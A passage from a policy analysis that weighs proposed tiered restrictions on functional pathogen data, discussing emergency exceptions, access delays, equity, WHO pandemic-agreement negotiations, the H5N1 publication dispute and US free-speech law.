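The commentary objects that the exception would be hardest to use in the weeks when it mattered most. In January 2020, a panel would have had to decide before anyone knew how far the virus would spread, perhaps at its first meeting. The WHO's experience supports this objection. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January, could not agree, and backed declaring an international emergency only on 30 January. The controls would have stayed in place for 20 days after the genome appeared if that declaration had been the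 trigger for lifting them, or 61 days if the trigger had been the WHO's description of the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March.

The exception may also be too narrow. It covers the pathogen causing the outbreak, but scientists facing a new virus rely heavily on what they know about its relatives. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine used a method of stabilising the spike protein that researchers had developed earlier on the coronavirus that causes MERS. Under the draft levels, new functional data on MERS could have stayed restricted throughout the COVID-19 pandemic, unless someone decided that the exception covered the whole coronavirus family.

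An automatic trigger would be faster than a panel. For example, restrictions could lapse as soon as a national health agency confirmed that a new virus was spreading between people. However, a false alarm would make dangerous measurements permanently public.

Widening access in an emergency would be safer than publishing the data. Governments could vet vaccine developers, public health laboratories and academic groups in advance, and a duty officer at the database could then admit all of them within hours. Publication could wait for the panel's decision. The July 2026 American policy on laboratory research provides for expedited review, but that still requires a committee to meet. However, vetting people in advance favours those whom officials already know, and in 2020 a lot of useful work came from scientists who had never studied coronaviruses.

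Some of the proposed security tools would also work badly in an outbreak. The software would look for sudden surges in downloads and logins from unexpected countries, both of which are common in an emergency. Recognising people by how they type takes months of records for each user, so this method could not verify anyone who had just joined. A host would need to plan in advance which checks to relax.

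#### Measuring the delay

A committee's reported decision times will understate the delay, which runs from when one laboratory has a result to when a team elsewhere can use it. That period includes filling in forms, getting an institution's signature, moving code into an unfamiliar computing environment and waiting for someone to check the output. An assessment should also count the researchers who give up or never apply. It is fair to compare the delay with current practice, in which many laboratories keep their data to themselves until they have written a paper.

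The longest delays in access matter more than the average delay. If infections double every five days, a two-week delay means about seven times as many people have caught the disease by the time the result arrives. Not every delay has that effect, since vaccine trials and manufacturing may be what is holding up the response, but it is hard to know in advance which dataset will hold it up. A timed rehearsal with an invented virus would be a cheap way to test whether an exception works before anyone needs it.

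### Defensive research that needs the same data

Even between outbreaks, much of the work that protects people depends on the data the proposal would restrict. Vaccine designers need to know which parts of a virus can change without weakening it. Anyone forecasting variants needs measurements of how mutations affect immune evasion, which are BDL-3 data. BDL-2 includes comparisons of how well diagnostic tests detect different variants. These could show an attacker how to avoid detection, but test makers need them to know when their products have stopped working. The National Academies describe methods that combine genomes with records of who met whom to work out how a disease entered a population and spread. A cautious reviewer might want to prevent that combination of datasets.

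A release from September 2026 shows how much research the lowest restricted level could cover. In *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*, Han, Narain and colleagues used two versions of AlphaFold to predict protein shapes across 2,812 sets of viral proteins, from 23 virus families that matter to human health. They also predicted which proteins join in pairs, with high confidence in 8,028 pairs. They grouped similar pairs into 1,598 kinds of contact between proteins, 471 of which resembled nothing scientists had found by experiment. The results include new information on surface proteins that vaccines target, and accurate predictions of where viral enzymes cut other proteins, which could help scientists design antiviral drugs.

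A release of AI-predicted viral protein structures includes models of how the proteins interact. Such models had previously been available for only a handful of the viruses covered, according to *Epidemic preparedness boost with new AI-generated knowledge on virus proteins*, an announcement by SIB, the Swiss bioinformatics institute that helped choose the viruses. The release also contains the first predicted structures of nearly 7,800 viral proteins. Anyone can browse the structures or download the whole set. The team included researchers from Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development.

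Under the draft levels, all of this data would be at least BDL-1. Users would need accounts, and download limits would stop them from taking the full set at once. A strict reviewer could assign it to BDL-3, which includes data on interactions between proteins that affect how a human virus spreads or evades immunity. That would move a public website into a trusted research environment. The move would do little for security and would mainly burden researchers who lack the computing power to repeat the predictions themselves.

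Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controls would benefit science in ways beyond letting developers share more models openly. Common standards for classifying data could make datasets easier to train on, although governments can set such standards without restricting access to the data. Their strongest argument is that rules scientists design calmly now would probably be better than rules a government imposes in a hurry after an attack.

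Controls on functional data could still be justified despite these drawbacks, because they would involve few laboratories and approved researchers could continue their work. But the drawbacks are a strong argument against BDL-1 in its present form, which would affect far more scientists than the higher levels for little gain in security.

### Researchers without a large institution

Access systems tend to favour institutions over individuals. Under the proposal, an institution would sign the agreement governing how its researchers use the data, and users would need formal accreditation for data at BDL-2 and above. Big universities have offices to handle such contracts, but a start-up, a small college or a hospital in a poor country may not, and an independent researcher may have no institution to sign for them.

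The technology adds to the gap because some of the tools for the top levels need specialised hardware, which Bloomfield and colleagues say is not widely available to academic researchers. The proposed shared platform would help small laboratories, but a user fee that is small for a drug company could be too high for a doctoral student. Waiving fees for academic and public health users would be simple, and would cost little if the top levels affect as few laboratories as Pannu expects.

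Discretion over who gets access is a harder problem than money. Scientists who applied for NIH genetic data have complained that some refusals seemed arbitrary or intended to block disfavoured lines of study. A right of appeal would help, but researchers without a legal department are less likely to use it. Written criteria and published figures on refusals, by country and type of institution, would make bias easier to spot.

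The unfairness would be greatest for scientists in countries where new diseases emerge. They may supply the samples that others use to produce restricted data, then need a foreign host's permission to see measurements of a virus infecting their own patients. If that happened often, some countries would stop sending samples.

### International duties to share pathogens

Governments have been negotiating over that exchange for years. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's decision-making body, adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Its Article 12 calls for countries to share pathogen samples and genetic sequences rapidly and, "on an equal footing", the resulting benefits, such as vaccines.

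The Pandemic Agreement is not in force. It cannot open for signature until countries finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and 60 countries must then join (Greenup and Morich, *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*, 2025). Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and got another year. After more talks in November, they were still aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

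*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two proposed models for the annex. The African countries' version would leave control of samples and raw data with the countries that provide them, while the European Union's would connect existing laboratories and databases through shared rules. In both, users of sequences would accept legally binding terms, and each sample would carry a permanent identifier so that others could trace it and its sequences. The models differ on whether users must register and whether they may download raw data. A host applying the data levels would have to decide the same two matters, but for security rather than fairness.

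In September 2026, negotiators for WHO member states moved towards defining "pathogens with pandemic potential" by combining a list with a risk assessment for new threats, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Many richer countries want governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying such a pathogen. Other countries want to assess the risk first, since a laboratory might find a new virus in remote wildlife where it threatens nobody. Countries have not agreed that sharing will be a legal duty.

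The annex concerns samples and sequences, so a country could probably restrict functional data without breaching it. The data levels would conflict with such a duty at BDL-1, which covers new viral sequences. A quick registration check might comply with the annex, especially if negotiators choose registered access, but a review that took weeks would not be "rapid". The United States left the WHO in January 2026, so this would mainly be a problem for the other countries whose cooperation the proposers need.

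#### GISAID

GISAID, a database that flu researchers launched in 2008, shows that sharing under conditions can work on a large scale. Some countries had been reluctant to put flu sequences in fully public databases, because others could publish or profit from them without giving credit. To address this concern, GISAID requires users to register under their own names, agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the data, and promise not to pass the sequences to unregistered people. During the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratories used it to share millions of coronavirus genomes.

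This is good evidence that scientists can still share data quickly when an account is required, and the requirement may even encourage them to share. But GISAID's terms protect the people who contribute data. They do not sort sequences by danger or require users to justify each project, so GISAID's success is weak evidence about the upper levels. GISAID has also suspended some researchers' access, and critics have complained that its decisions are hard to understand or challenge. A biosecurity host would have stronger reasons for secrecy and could easily attract the same complaints.

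Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that conditions on information are the wrong tool even for achieving fairness. Love, who works for the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, thinks they impede the collaboration needed to develop vaccines quickly, and that tracking who used which sequence may be technically impractical. Love would have governments enforce benefit-sharing when a company seeks approval to sell a product. That is a sensible alternative for vaccines, but biosecurity has no equivalent, because people who make biological weapons don't seek approval for them. The closest is DNA screening, which comes late and can miss things. Love's doubts about tracking also apply to the watermarks and audit logs in the data proposal.

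### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The best-known attempt to withhold biological results was eventually abandoned. In autumn 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed two papers on H5N1 bird flu, one by Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin. Both described mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The board recommended publishing the main finding but leaving out details that could help someone reproduce the viruses. Its advice was not binding (CIDRAP, *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*), but the NIH agreed with it, and *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back.

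In February 2012 the WHO brought together a group of mostly flu researchers, who concluded that redacting the papers made no sense. The authors then clarified and revised the papers. At the end of March the board met again, heard unpublished data and a classified briefing, and changed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision.

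NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The revised papers did not seem to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so they would not directly enable misuse in the near term. New evidence from the field suggested that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance and help officials choose vaccine strains. Members also feared that other countries would think the United States was hiding useful health information and would cooperate less.

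The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's modified viruses did appear to be as dangerous as the original strain, and that the paper would immediately help someone misuse the research. They also doubted the benefits, because surveillance systems of the time could not detect a newly transmissible flu virus before it spread. In April the NIH's director and the health secretary accepted the majority's view, according to the *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins* (2012). The Dutch government was still conducting its own review of Fouchier's work.

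The board did not reject restriction in principle, though critics of data controls could cite its reversal as proof that restrictions on science collapse under pressure. It changed its mind largely because its assessment of the danger changed, and it still advised against including any further information that would enable someone to make a virus both lethal and airborne. The majority and the dissenters also agreed on a "critical need" for some way to give sensitive findings to people with a legitimate use for them. Without one, the details had to be either published to everyone or withheld from nearly everyone, including health officials in countries where the virus was circulating.

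Trusted research environments could supply what the board lacked, if officials built them before the next dispute. The vote on Fouchier's paper is also a reason to be cautious about expert panels, because eighteen people with the same papers and classified briefing split two to one on whether the data were dangerous.

### What American free-speech law allows

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects scientific publication, and courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", a government order that stops someone from publishing. They presume such an order is unconstitutional unless the government shows that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to block the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on hydrogen bomb design, but it dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

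The government avoided this problem over bird flu by asking the journals to withhold details instead of ordering them to. In *Balancing scientific freedom and national security* (2012), two Georgetown University professors, John Kraemer and Lawrence Gostin, concluded that the request did not violate the First Amendment, though they preferred a fair and transparent process run by research organisations. An order to withhold a dataset because of what an AI model might learn from it would be much harder to defend. Someone would have to train a model, use it to design a virus and then make the virus before any harm occurred, so a court might well find that the harm was not immediate.

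#### Data the government holds

The government has a much stronger legal position when it controls access to its own data. The Supreme Court has said repeatedly that the Constitution gives the public no general right to information the government holds. Refusing someone a file from a federal database does not stop them from publishing what they already know or can find out on their own. The NIH could therefore restrict new functional data in its repositories without having to meet the test for prior restraint.

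In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred pharmacies from selling doctors' prescribing records for use in drug marketing. The Court reasoned that creating and sharing information is speech, and it distinguished these records, which were in private hands, from information held by the state. A rule meant to prevent a pandemic would have a far stronger justification than Vermont's. But the case suggests that a scientist with a privately funded dataset could challenge a law against sharing it, and might win if the law were broad or vague.

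Officials who control access still can't use that power to punish opinions. If a host refused data to researchers because it disliked their conclusions about the origin of a pandemic, for example, the researchers would have a good legal case. Clear criteria would therefore make a policy fairer and easier to defend in court.

#### Conditions on grants

Governments can also attach conditions to research money. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Funding and the First Amendment* explains that Congress has broad power to ensure recipients use public funds for the purpose it intended, but the government cannot deny someone a benefit on grounds that infringe their freedom of speech. The institute calls the doctrine confusing and even incoherent. In practice, a lot depends on whether a condition governs only the funded project or reaches beyond it. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down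 a rule requiring groups that received money to fight AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule dictated what they said outside the programme.

A grant could probably require laboratories to deposit the measurements it funds in a restricted database, since that condition defines what the government is buying. A condition that a university restrict all its pathogen data, including data funded by a charity, would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge. Courts can also reject limits on the funded project itself. In 1991 a federal court struck down a clause in an NIH contract that required Stanford University to get official approval before publishing preliminary findings.

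Courts may now look at such conditions more sceptically. Edwards (2025), a law professor, concludes that most of the Trump administration's threats to university funding, and conditions on it, violate the First Amendment. A narrow rule on where to store hazardous measurements differs greatly from pressure on what a university says or teaches. But universities that have just fought the government over their grants have reason to distrust a new condition on research, even a sensible one.

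Access limits and funding conditions are easier to defend than publication bans because the government is deciding what to do with its own data and money. A law that binds every scientist, as the proposers want, would also cover privately funded data but would face the strongest constitutional challenge. Congress could reduce the legal risk by limiting the law to a few kinds of measurement and leaving scientists free to publish their methods and conclusions.

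The checks on what leaves a trusted research environment may be the part most open to legal challenge. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that hosts could let researchers take out only statistics and vetted summaries that nobody could act on. If a government official did the vetting, a scientist who wanted to publish more could call it prior restraint. A university enforcing the same limits under a contract the scientist had signed would be in a better legal position, although a court might treat its decisions as the government's if federal law dictated them.
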